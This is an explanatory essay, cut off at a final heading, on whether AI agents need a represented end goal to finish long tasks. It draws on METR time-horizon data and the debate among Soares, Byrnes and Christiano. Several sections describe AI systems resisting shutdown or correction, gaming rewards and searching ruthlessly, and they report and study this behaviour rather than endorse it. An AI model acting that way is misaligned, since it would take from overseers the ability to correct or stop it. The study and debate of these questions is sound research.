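# Whether long tasks can be completed one step at a time, without a represented end goal

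## What it means to work without a represented end goal

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Most current agents consist of a language model, which is a neural network that produces text, and a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software that prompts the model, runs its actions and returns the results. These agents now finish software work that would take a skilled person days, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think the agent repeatedly picks a plausible next step based on the information it has, using habits learned from human examples. Others think hard, open-ended work requires a search that chooses between options by predicting their outcomes, so the intended result must be represented somewhere in the system.

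Suppose a company wants to move a large program from an old date-handling library (a package of ready-made code) to a new one. An engineer swaps the libraries and runs the test suite, a collection of small automatic checks for mistakes, and 900 of the 3,000 tests fail. The engineer tells an agent to fix the next failing test and to keep going until none fails. The agent reads the first error message, opens the file where the error arose, replaces the old function call and runs the tests again. Now 899 fail, or 870 if the same mistake was in a shared file, or 915 if the repair broke something else. After several hundred rounds, every test passes and the company has its migrated program. Nobody wrote a plan, so where was the end goal while the agent was editing the two-hundredth file?

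The *end goal* of a task is the final state that the task should bring about, which in this example is a program that works entirely on the new library. A *represented end goal* is one that something in the system encodes in a form that influences the choice of steps. A sentence about the migration in a document that the agent never opens doesn't qualify, because it encodes the end goal but influences no steps. The test suite influences every step, but it encodes the end goal only roughly, because an agent could make all the checks pass by writing a wrapper that imitates the old library or by deleting the checks.

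### Ways of choosing a step

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, and can be illustrated with a toy problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a square grid with walls, one cell at a time, until it reached a goal cell. A *policy* is a rule that maps the present situation, or the history so far, to an action. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A *world model* predicts the state that follows from each action in each state. In the grid, that is the neighbouring cell, or the same cell if a wall is in the way.

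Suppose that entering the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns nothing. *Greedy choice* means taking the action with the highest immediate score. Six moves from the goal, every action scores zero, so greedy choice gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Lookahead* means choosing among actions by predicting their later consequences. The agent traces possible routes in its world model, finds one that ends at the goal and takes its first step. *Consequentialist search* is the general name for generating possible actions and selecting those whose predicted outcomes best serve an aim.

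A *value function* scores each state by how good the future reachable from it is. If every move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, a cell five moves from the goal is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and a cell seven moves away is worth 0.9⁶, about 0.53. An agent standing between the two only needs to compare its neighbours' scores, and if the scores are exact, repeating this comparison at each step produces the best route. The system did the planning computation earlier, while learning the scores. *Amortised planning* extends the idea to the policy itself. The system plans during training and stores the result in the policy, so it needs little or no planning when it acts.

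*Imitation learning* trains a system to do what a demonstrator, usually a person, would do in each context. The demonstrator may well have had the finished program in mind. A system that copies the demonstrator closely enough will do the work in the same order, whether or not it also learns the thinking behind that order. *Local step choice* is any way of picking the next action from what is now in view without working out where it leads. Both greedy choice and plain imitation can be local in this sense.

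Scaffolds differ in a similar way. In a *reactive loop*, the model picks one action, sees the result and picks the next, as in the migration. In a *plan-and-execute* scaffold, the model first writes a list of steps and then carries it out, with or without revising it.

### Where an end goal can sit

The most obvious place to represent an end goal is the prompt, the text the model receives. "Move this program to the new library" includes the end goal, while "fix the next failing test" leaves it out. The end goal can also drop out of the prompt during a long task, because scaffolds often shorten or summarise early text once the record grows too long for the model to take in.

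The end goal can also be represented outside the model in a written plan, where a person can read it. For example, a file might list the modules to convert and finish with "remove the old library." Many to-do lists contain only steps, however, and an agent can complete them all without any description of the result they are meant to produce.

A goal could also be represented in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Nobody can read these directly, so researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recover particular facts from them. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, after stating the goal in the prompt. Before the model began to reason, their better probe identified the contents of around 70% of grid cells and placed the goal within two cells of its true position on average, even on 15 by 15 grids. Once the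 model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a different probe, for the next action, had risen from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seems to start with a rough representation of the goal's location, which gives way to information about the next move. When the researchers overwrote activations, the model's choices changed only if they overwrote all the layers at once, not a single layer. Probes can show that activations encode a goal, but the experiment leaves open whether the encoded goal influences the model's choices, which the definition also requires.

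A value function encodes an end goal indirectly. Its scores rise toward the goal cell, so an agent that follows them gets there, even if no part of the system explicitly describes that cell. The end goal stays the same when the instructions change, unless the value function takes the instructions as an input.

The environment can also contain the end goal. A test suite, for example, specifies in advance much of what a finished program must do. Partly finished work can prompt the next step without specifying the final state. When two hundred files already use the new library, the agent can copy the pattern into the next one.

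Finally, the end goal may not be represented anywhere during the task. An agent that has copied a release routine from thousands of programmers (update the version number, run the checks, write the notes, publish) may produce a finished release out of habit alone, although those programmers had the goal in mind.

Calling an agent's goal unrepresented is therefore not very informative unless one specifies where it is missing. The migration agent has no explicit plan, and its instruction states only half of the goal, that no test should fail. A probe might still recover the migration from the model's activations, because a model that has processed many such projects could infer the purpose from the error messages. The tests also encode a rough version of the goal throughout. The grid agent is nearly the reverse case, since its prompt states the goal explicitly but it has no test suite. Part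 of the disagreement is about whether to consider the language model alone or together with its scaffold and tests, because a claim that is true of the model alone can be false of the whole system.

### Looking ahead, representing the outcome, and persisting

People who argue over whether an agent "has a goal" are often asking different questions. They may mean whether it looks ahead, whether it represents the final outcome, or whether it keeps pursuing that outcome as situations change. Showing that an agent does one of these is weak evidence that it does the others.

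Looking ahead is separate from representing an end goal. A simple chess program can examine every line of play four moves deep and choose the one that leaves it with the most pieces, even if checkmate appears nowhere in its scoring. If the migration agent has the full instruction in its prompt, the end goal is represented, and the instruction keeps it from writing a wrapper around the old library. But the agent may still repair whichever error comes up first and predict nothing. A car's navigation system does both, since it stores the destination and computes the whole route. It is also somewhat persistent. It recovers from a missed turn, but it drops the destination as soon as the driver enters another. Persistence comes in degrees, depending on which changes a system's pursuit of its goal survives.

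The migration loop keeps going with hardly any of this inside the model. The engineer can stop it overnight and restart it the next day with a different model, and it will still work toward the same end because the tests are still there.

The grid experiments include a modest test of persistence. Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and the agent did about equally well on all of them. In another test, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent thus kept pursuing the goal in its prompt when the grid was rearranged, but a habit from training sometimes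 diverted it.

### How long a long task is

The usual unit for the length of a task is human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, using 170 tasks in research and software engineering. METR describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then gets six attempts per task, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

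p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The constants a and b vary by agent. The *50% time horizon* is e^(a/b), the human time at which p equals one half.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the agent itself typically works several times faster. The agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

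Under METR's rule for what counts as one task, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The migration is a long task in this sense if its repairs interact, but if the nine hundred failures are independent, it is a collection of short tasks and its success is little evidence about long ones.

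By early 2026 agents were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that were too hard for the model. Cotra noted that it solved 14 of the 19 tasks METR put at more than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents elsewhere had written a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

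After adding much longer tasks, METR published its next round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest estimate is about one working week of human time, for models that include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the estimate are themselves estimates, since few people have been paid to spend weeks on a test.

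METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the newest estimate, a 40-hour week, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying the horizon by ten also doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes took much less progress than going from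 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger doubt is whether METR's results extend to other kinds of work. Its established suite consists of self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can check. In the November round METR added work that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with records of everyday work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's headline 50%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a task has a checkable result, somebody has already written down its end goal. The week-long figure is strong evidence about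 such tasks, but weak evidence about jobs where nobody can yet describe the finished result.

### Why it matters for control

METR studies long tasks partly because of the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Its capability research aims to find better predictors of abilities that could lead to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Some AI safety researchers argue that an agent can finish long tasks in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to some target, and that such an agent would treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle to get around. If they are right, the danger grows with the ability to finish long tasks, and a rising time horizon is itself a warning. If the end goal can instead stay in a prompt or a test suite, people can read and change it, and an agent may be very capable without any aim that lasts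 beyond the task. Developers would then have good reason to keep the goal there. Some of these agents would still be unsafe, since a loop that restarts until a check passes will continue past the point where a sensible person would have stopped to ask.

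## The case that long tasks require steering toward an outcome

Researchers who link long tasks to loss of control rely on an argument that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2023. Commentators were pointing out that language models didn't seem to want anything, and were asking when the people who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares replied that AI was bad at long projects and showed little that resembled desire, and that these were "more-or-less the same fact." He argued that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI became good at long projects without seeming to want things more. He admitted that the post was vague and wrote that the point seemed almost tautological.

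### Why the reasoner has to stay

The argument starts from the observation that long projects run into surprises. In the migration, the new library might turn out to lack a function, or a colleague might rewrite a shared file halfway through. Soares had explained in an earlier discussion why planning for every surprise in advance fails. Suppose a biologist's research consists of 20 experiments with three possible results each. A plan that covered every sequence of results would need 3²⁰ branches, about 3.5 billion, and on many of them the planner would have to invent a theory to explain the strange results. A biologist who responds to results as they come in only has to make sense of the 20 that occur. Soares calls reasoners "a way of compressing plans." Even chess has too many possible games for a program to list all its moves at the start, so it has to run again after each reply.

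Soares concluded that an AI consulted only for plans can do one of four things. It can find no plan, run out of memory and time, recommend running a reasoner during the task, or ask for each new observation and return one local action at a time. The first two are useless, and the last two require something to keep reasoning until the task is over.

This part of the argument is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether an end goal is necessary. The reactive loop in the migration also responds to whatever happens, by reading the latest error message. A short rule such as "fix the next failing test" covers billions of branches, because it applies whatever the last result was. The size of the tree rules out a complete written plan, but it doesn't show whether a policy or a search should replace it.

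### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Soares argues that a reasoner that took up a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one. A system that reliably reaches a distant target must therefore keep turning back toward it and finding ways around obstacles. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

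By this definition, wanting comes in degrees. A chess program that forces checkmate however its opponent plays wants checkmate to a small degree. The more an AI's success depends on making and revising long plans, the more consistently it will push the world into particular states, and so the more it wants.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less supporting argument, that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue or the one users asked for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to descendants in the ancestral environment, but birth control now lets people satisfy them without having children. In the same way, training could give an AI a mix of aims that were merely correlated with high scores. If the AI has also become good at removing obstacles, it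 will resist being shut down.

The definition covers only persistence, one of the three things people mean by "having a goal." Soares says it makes no claim about the AI's internal states, but he also finds it hard to imagine that a planner this persistent doesn't contain "some reasonably strong optimization." That second claim is about internal states, so it needs a separate argument.

### Learning routes and learning the map

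Yudkowsky and Soares make part of this case in the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's companion website, defines wanting as reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, which includes anticipating obstacles. The 2023 definition required an AI only to get past obstacles, so the newer one adds some lookahead.

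Another page on the site, *The Road to Wanting*, explains why evolution keeps producing creatures that act as if they want things. Its first example is a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70 and 74°F without predicting anything. If its sensor sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. A digger wasp is a little more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that whenever he moved a wasp's cricket away from her burrow while she was inside, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, though Yudkowsky and Soares concede that she may only have been following a slightly less rigid rule. They speculate that a beaver can treat a leak in its dam as a problem to fix by any means that work, and can look for different twigs when the first ones are rotten.

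Yudkowsky and Soares think that animals evolved the ability to plan because searching over plans with a world model generalises better than memorised behaviour. A driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make one trip, while a driver who has learned the street map can work out new ones. In a town with 50 destinations, a driver relying on memory would need 2,450 routes to travel between every pair, counting each direction separately. They add that the change can be gradual, because if planning helped only at the human level, mice would have saved energy by keeping brains as small as a spider's.

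This is a good reason to expect some planning in systems that face unfamiliar situations. It is a weaker reason for a language model, which has read accounts of a great many trips and may seldom need a route that nobody has described. The thermostat also steers without predicting anything, because the engineer who designed it had already worked out the effect of switching on the heater. With the right training, an AI could do the same on much harder tasks.

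The book's website also gives a commercial reason to expect goal-seeking AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that companies are making their systems agentic because users and investors want it, and *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that passivity conflicts with usefulness. Both may be right, but they concern what companies will choose to build, and customers might pay for persistent agents even if long tasks could be done without them.

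### Whether the definition is empty

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book on the Computational Complexity blog, accepts that a crafty AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Some commenters under Soares's post had suspected that the claim was true only by definition. One pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, a numerical score for how much an agent prefers each outcome, so describing an AI as a maximiser predicts nothing. This objection doesn't apply to Soares's definition, because some behaviour fails to meet it. A rock that rolls into the first ravine doesn't meet it, and neither does an agent that finishes one project by luck, because each would fail from a slightly different starting point.

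Chess is a harder case for this definition of wanting, because a chess program plans well but does nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board. Another commenter argued that if the program counts as wanting to win, then wanting is a poor guide to behaviour outside the game, and if it doesn't, then AI can make long plans without wanting. Soares accepts that the program wants checkmate to some degree. This keeps the definition consistent, but it means a system can want an outcome strongly within one domain and be indifferent to everything else.

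A third commenter used a system's success at one task to bound the chance that obstacles would defeat it at another. An X-wrench is an event that stops less able systems from achieving X but not more able ones. A system that achieves X with probability 1 − ε must overcome all X-wrenches except a set with probability at most ε. For a different outcome Y, let δ be the probability of events that obstruct Y without obstructing X. If the system can use the same skills to pursue Y, the chance that an obstacle to Y defeats it is at most ε + δ.

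Suppose the migration agent succeeds 95% of the time, so ε is 0.05. If Y is migrating a similar program, δ might be 0.02, and the agent should fail at most 7% of the time. If Y is staying switched on while the company's engineers try to turn it off, almost all the obstacles are new, so δ might be 0.9. The bound on failure is then 95%, which guarantees almost nothing. The argument that long tasks lead to danger therefore also has to assume that the easiest way to learn X is to acquire a much more general ability to overcome obstacles, and that this ability is enough for Y as well. The commenter thought this was plausible, but also plausibly false. The driver with the map is the best argument for it, since learning the town is easier than learning 2,450 routes. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that wanting matters for risk only if a new prompt can't change it.

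The migration loop also meets the definition, since it reaches the same end from almost any set of failing tests, even after a change of model. Soares can fairly reply that this is his point, and that the tests and the loop steer the task. But then an agent can want an outcome in his sense while the model inside it only makes local choices at each step. His argument therefore supports the view that something must keep a long task on target much more strongly than the view that the model must represent the target.

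### Two explanations for an impressive feat

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the brain. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he imagines an AI that founds innovative companies and runs them for years, or invents new scientific paradigms. Its ability to find the right actions needs an explanation other than chance. If one action in ten were good enough at each of 100 steps, an AI that chose at random would get through all of them with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

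Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. The first is consequentialism, in which the AI has what amount to desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning with a world model both produce this. The second is imitation of people. Developers train a model to predict what a skilled person would do in many contexts, and the model then does it. Language models are unusual because their predictions turn directly into behaviour. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by outputting its predictions. A person who predicts a friend's next word still has to work out how to move the larynx to say it.

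In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes wrote that when a language model outputs a step in a skilful plan, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have written it in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AI, he wrote, 99% of the explanation would be that the step belongs to an explicit plan the AI wants to carry out because of past and current rewards.

Byrnes expects only consequentialism to produce ruthlessness, by which he means a willingness to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, with no concern for whether anyone lives or dies. A search for whatever raises an objective considers every available means, including those that its designers never thought to forbid. If the objective is to make the human happy, a powerful enough search might arrive at drugging the human by force, and a penalty for lying in practice penalizes only the lies that are caught. Byrnes says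 that people who built such systems in the 2010s know this from experience, and he cites examples that DeepMind collected of AI systems earning high scores in unintended ways. Imitation doesn't lead to ruthlessness by default, because the people the model copies mostly aren't ruthless.

Humans are an obvious difficulty for Byrnes's argument, since they pursue outcomes and most of them care about others. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans social instincts and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a powerful AI, though he thinks a solution probably exists. His claim is therefore about what current methods would produce, and someone who thinks the engineering problem is easy can accept most of his argument without sharing his pessimism.

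Byrnes then argues that ruthless superintelligence is the default outcome whether or not language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. If they do, as he expects, they will never work things out far beyond what people have written, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence by drawing on consequentialism. If someone instead gets language models to go far beyond human examples, it will have to be by giving them the full power of consequentialism.

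He cites human history as evidence that consequentialism can go so far. People with much the same brains as their Pleistocene ancestors invented writing, science and industry without being given training data. He thinks a language model can imitate someone who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and can imitate the same person after a month of study. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning in between well enough to master a subject that no one has yet invented. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are some evidence against this claim, though finding a new proof in an existing field is a smaller achievement than creating a new field.

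### Whether there is a third explanation

Byrnes's argument works only if his list of two approaches is complete, and several readers of his post doubted that it was. He concedes that it omits ordinary programming, which achieves impressive things but which he doesn't expect to produce superintelligence. He argues, reasonably but far from conclusively, that if another approach could plausibly produce it, many people would be working on that approach and he would have heard of it.

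Readers suggested several other candidates. One was an elaborate scaffold that calls language models wherever they help. Byrnes replied that the new knowledge would pile up in the prompt, and that models handle large bodies of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas badly. Another was to have a model think at length and then train it on its own best work. Byrnes expects mistakes to enter the training data and compound in later rounds unless some outside standard of success filters them out, and that standard would act as an objective. A third reader observed that people constantly learn from surprising events, which is neither copying nor obviously pursuing an outcome. Such learning improves a world model, but something else still has to turn that model into action.

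The essay *social agency*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the two explanations are separate. Byrnes had used ordering a cake well in advance as an example of foresight with a learned world model. The essay proposes instead that he has picked up a social habit that links thinking about food with ordering it early. Its author reports never having thought of ordering food a week ahead, despite liking cake. If much human foresight is like this, people may owe more of their achievements to imitation than Byrnes allows. The example is minor, though, and imitation doesn't explain how the first person came to order ahead.

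A bigger problem is that the word "consequentialism" covers so much. In an older exchange, Byrnes called it a continuum, with GPT-3 at the bottom. He included even agents that learn from rewards without a world model, because they choose actions by Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Byrnes counts this as consequentialist because the agent learned its Q-values by experiencing consequences. But it is also amortised planning, and the agent doesn't predict outcomes when it acts.

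Byrnes's argument is therefore about where skill comes from, and it can be right even if the agent chooses each step locally. The distinction between learning from imitation and learning from rewards is also less sharp if consequentialism is a continuum. A model could get half its ability from each, and Byrnes doesn't say how far along the scale ruthlessness begins. He expects the influence of imitation to fade as a system keeps learning from an objective over long periods. Some of his readers think developers could keep training the model's character during that time.

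### What the arguments predict

Soares's claim that skill at long tasks comes with persistence toward the assigned result is true almost by definition, so it predicts little. Yudkowsky has cited OpenAI's model o1, which worked around a broken software service to win a hacking challenge that should have been unwinnable. The model persisted, but toward the target in its instructions. The riskier prediction is that capable agents will also overcome obstacles unrelated to the task, such as attempts to correct them or switch them off, and will do so for aims that nobody gave them. METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to about a week, so this riskier prediction is due for testing.

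Soares attached no measure or date to the claim. One critic forecast that if AI learned to write novels that could compete with published ones, there was an 85% chance that it could do so while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like," and that this was almost the whole disagreement. In another exchange, Soares did make a checkable prediction that forthcoming models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would not come up with the indirect answers that later researchers gave to the question of what a superintelligent machine should aim for. However, that would test original thinking, and a model could pass without wanting anything.

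Soares and Byrnes also disagree about today's agents. Soares thinks an agent that finishes a week of familiar software work should already show a good deal of wanting. Byrnes allows that imitation might explain nearly all of such work, and expects consequentialism to become indispensable only well beyond human examples. Asked what would change his mind, he named three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from scratch on rewards alone and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reward training made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if trained models produced results that their pretrained versions had odds of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of producing.

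Byrnes's view of current models draws on 2025 research that played down what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining. A reader of the post pointed out that reinforcement learning has since become a growing share of language model training. If reinforcement learning is now what lets agents finish week-long jobs, then by Byrnes's reasoning those agents already draw on consequentialism, and they should be getting more ruthless as their time horizons grow.

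## The case that well-chosen next steps are enough

People who doubt that long tasks require a goal-seeking AI tend to hold one of two views. The strong view is that no part of the system needs the end goal, because the model can choose good steps by imitation and the half-finished work shows what remains to be done. The moderate view is that the prompt and scaffold contain the end goal, while the model only chooses each next step. If an agent finishes a week of work with the end goal in its prompt, that supports the moderate view but not the strong one.

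### Imitation without a stated goal

The strong view has older relatives in the work of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but language models give it a new mechanism, because they learn from records of how a great many people continued half-finished work. Suppose that people in situation s had various goals g, and that someone with goal g took action a with probability π(a | s, g). A system that copies these people without knowing their goals learns the average:

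π(a | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) π(a | s, g)

Here P(g | s) is the share of people in that situation who had goal g. The average is a good guide if the situation leaves little doubt about the goal, or if all the likely goals call for the same step.

Without the instruction or the test suite, the agent in the migration example would only have to continue the program. If 95% of the programmers who open such a project want to fix an unrelated bug and 5% want to replace the date library, an agent that copies them faithfully will usually look for bugs. Once someone has converted 200 files, the proportions may reverse, and copying is then enough to convert the next one. The strong view is therefore better at explaining how a project continues than how it starts.

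This view also has trouble explaining how a task ends. Habit is enough to end a release routine, but a project with no standard last step needs some sign that it is done. If a test suite provides that sign, part of the system represents the end goal.

A good copy might also infer the goal from the situation and act on it, and so have a represented end goal that nobody had given it. Its behaviour could look the same with or without such a goal, so only evidence from inside the model could settle whether it has one. Soares's critics mostly defended the moderate view, which doesn't depend on the answer.

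### Asking again at every step

Soares argued that an AI consulted for plans is useless unless something keeps reasoning during the task. One commenter replied that the user can keep asking. At each point, the scaffold would report what has happened and ask which action would now do most to bring about X. The commenter saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times.

Paul Christiano objected that it is unclear whether a system good at saying which action would most advance X also wants X. He proposed testing this by asking the same system about Y. It might keep pursuing what it pursued before, or it might just apply the same skill at predicting results to the new question.

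Christiano's point is easier to see if the model is treated as a function a = f(X, h), which takes an aim X and a history h and returns an action a. The system is persistent because the scaffold supplies the same X at every call, from step 1 to step 400. Suppose the engineer changes the instruction at noon to "go back to the old library." If Christiano is right, the agent will start undoing its morning's work. An agent that had adopted the migration as its own goal might stall or leave some files converted.

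Soares had listed asking for one action at a time among four possibilities, and he didn't deny that it could work. He said that the AI giving the answers would then be the one people need to align, that is, give the right aims. So he and his critics disagree less about whether the arrangement can finish long tasks than about what the model inside it will be like.

The commenter who proposed asking repeatedly also argued that a system can achieve long-run goals even if its core components don't share them, as corporations commonly do. An employee may care only about this week's review while a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting the work. The analogy supports the moderate view but not the strong one, because the corporation works only if someone, such as the manager, has the long-term aim.

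The same commenter suggested a way to train such a component. A person could review each hour of an AI's work on a six-month project and rate how good the actions seem for the long-term objective. At 40 hours a week, that gives about 1,000 ratings instead of one at the end. The AI would learn to take actions that the reviewer expects to turn out well. The commenter thought it would be far less likely to want the six-month result itself than an AI trained on final results, but it might also perform worse, perhaps much worse. The commenter added that the safety advantage would disappear if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from scaffolds that engineers understand. Since developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, the argument is weaker for current agents than it was in 2023.

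### Two senses of "want"

Christiano's sharpest criticism was that the argument for danger uses "want" in two senses. If someone asks a language model how to reach X despite obstacles, it will suggest ways around them, and if it is connected to tools, it will often reach X. By Soares's definition, it already wants X. But the usual arguments about AI risk require aims that people can't control or test for, such as a preference about the model's own training or one that stays the same across prompts.

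Christiano thought the case for danger switched between two senses of "wanting". It first claims that any system that completes a long task wanted, by definition, to complete it. It then claims that an AI that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. He called this a "sleight of hand", because the first claim holds for harmless wanting and the second requires the dangerous kind.

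A defender of Soares answered that these were separate stages of one argument. People should first agree that skill at long tasks comes with wanting, and only then ask whether the wants will be visible and controllable. The defender granted that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things. The defender worried about later models whose written reasoning no longer shows what they are doing. This is a fair reading of Soares's definition, but in giving it the defender also concedes that an agent's persistence at its assigned task is not, on its own, a sign of danger.

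Christiano expects a system that earns high reward across many different contexts to end up wanting reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence more than with task length. On his view, a very capable model that had only done short tasks might still be dangerous, so a rising time horizon is the wrong thing to watch.

### The model and the system around it

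Even if the model has no aim of its own, the whole system may have one. A commenter sympathetic to the moderate view gave the example of a calculator, which is plainly a tool, though a program that uses it to pursue some result in the world may not be.

The commenter called a model "goal-agnostic" if it meets two conditions. Nobody can usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The commenter thought that most language models meet both conditions after pretraining, while agents trained on rare and distant rewards do not. But even a prompt can turn a goal-agnostic model into part of a system that isn't goal-agnostic.

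There is also steady pressure in that direction, because letting the system deal with more of the obstacles itself becomes more efficient as problems get harder. The migration's engineer might first let the scaffold restart after a crash, then let it request access to other teams' files, and later let it start extra copies of the agent. Each change is sensible, but after enough of them the system could be hard to stop, even if nobody had trained a network with goals.

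An engineer controls a goal in a text file only as long as the rest of the system lets the engineer change it. Christiano's test of changing X to Y therefore has to apply to the whole system, including any copies still working from the old instruction.

### The forecast about novels

Soares gave writing a book series with lots of foreshadowing as one example of a long task. Christiano thought it was a poor example. A writer, human or AI, can decide what will happen, note it down, and then hint at it while writing the earlier chapters. The end goal is represented in the note rather than in the writer's desires.

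The critic who made the forecast about tool-like AI novelists used the same example, with a deadline of 1 December 2025. The critic gave a 70% chance that AI would by then be able to write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which book was which, or language models that agreed with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI could write such novels, the critic gave an 85% chance that a tool-like AI could do it, which implies about a 60% chance of good AI novels without general goal-seeking. The critic expected most of the apparent agency to come from a scaffold that prompted the model to plan, criticise, write and review in a loop.

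The deadline passed without a clear result, and nobody seems to have run the comparison. At the end of 2025, a commenter on *grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) was still proposing a proper contest. The organisers would run fully automated systems, using at least $1,000 of computing per novel, and then put the books on sale.

The nearest evidence concerns shorter texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 paired judgments of excerpts. When the models worked only from prompts, the 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human text, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for choosing the AI's version for its quality. The 516 general readers leaned toward the AI's version, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that by the summer of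 2026, readers couldn't tell AI short stories from human ones.

Whole books are harder for AI to write. *AutoFiction*, a research platform presented in 2026, hosts 41 AI-written books and collects reader feedback on them. Early readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but the books often failed to stay coherent throughout. They also repeated concepts, wandered into distracting details and had weak dialogue. The first half of the forecast had therefore probably not come true by its deadline, in which case the more interesting second half was never tested.

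This gives little support to either side. Soares would expect poor coherence from a writer that doesn't hold on to a target, but weak dialogue has little to do with targets, and stronger models have since come out. The dispute over how to measure "tool-like" also remained unresolved, though the critic offered to let people judge, for example by polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things.

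### Whether useful AI has to aim at the long term

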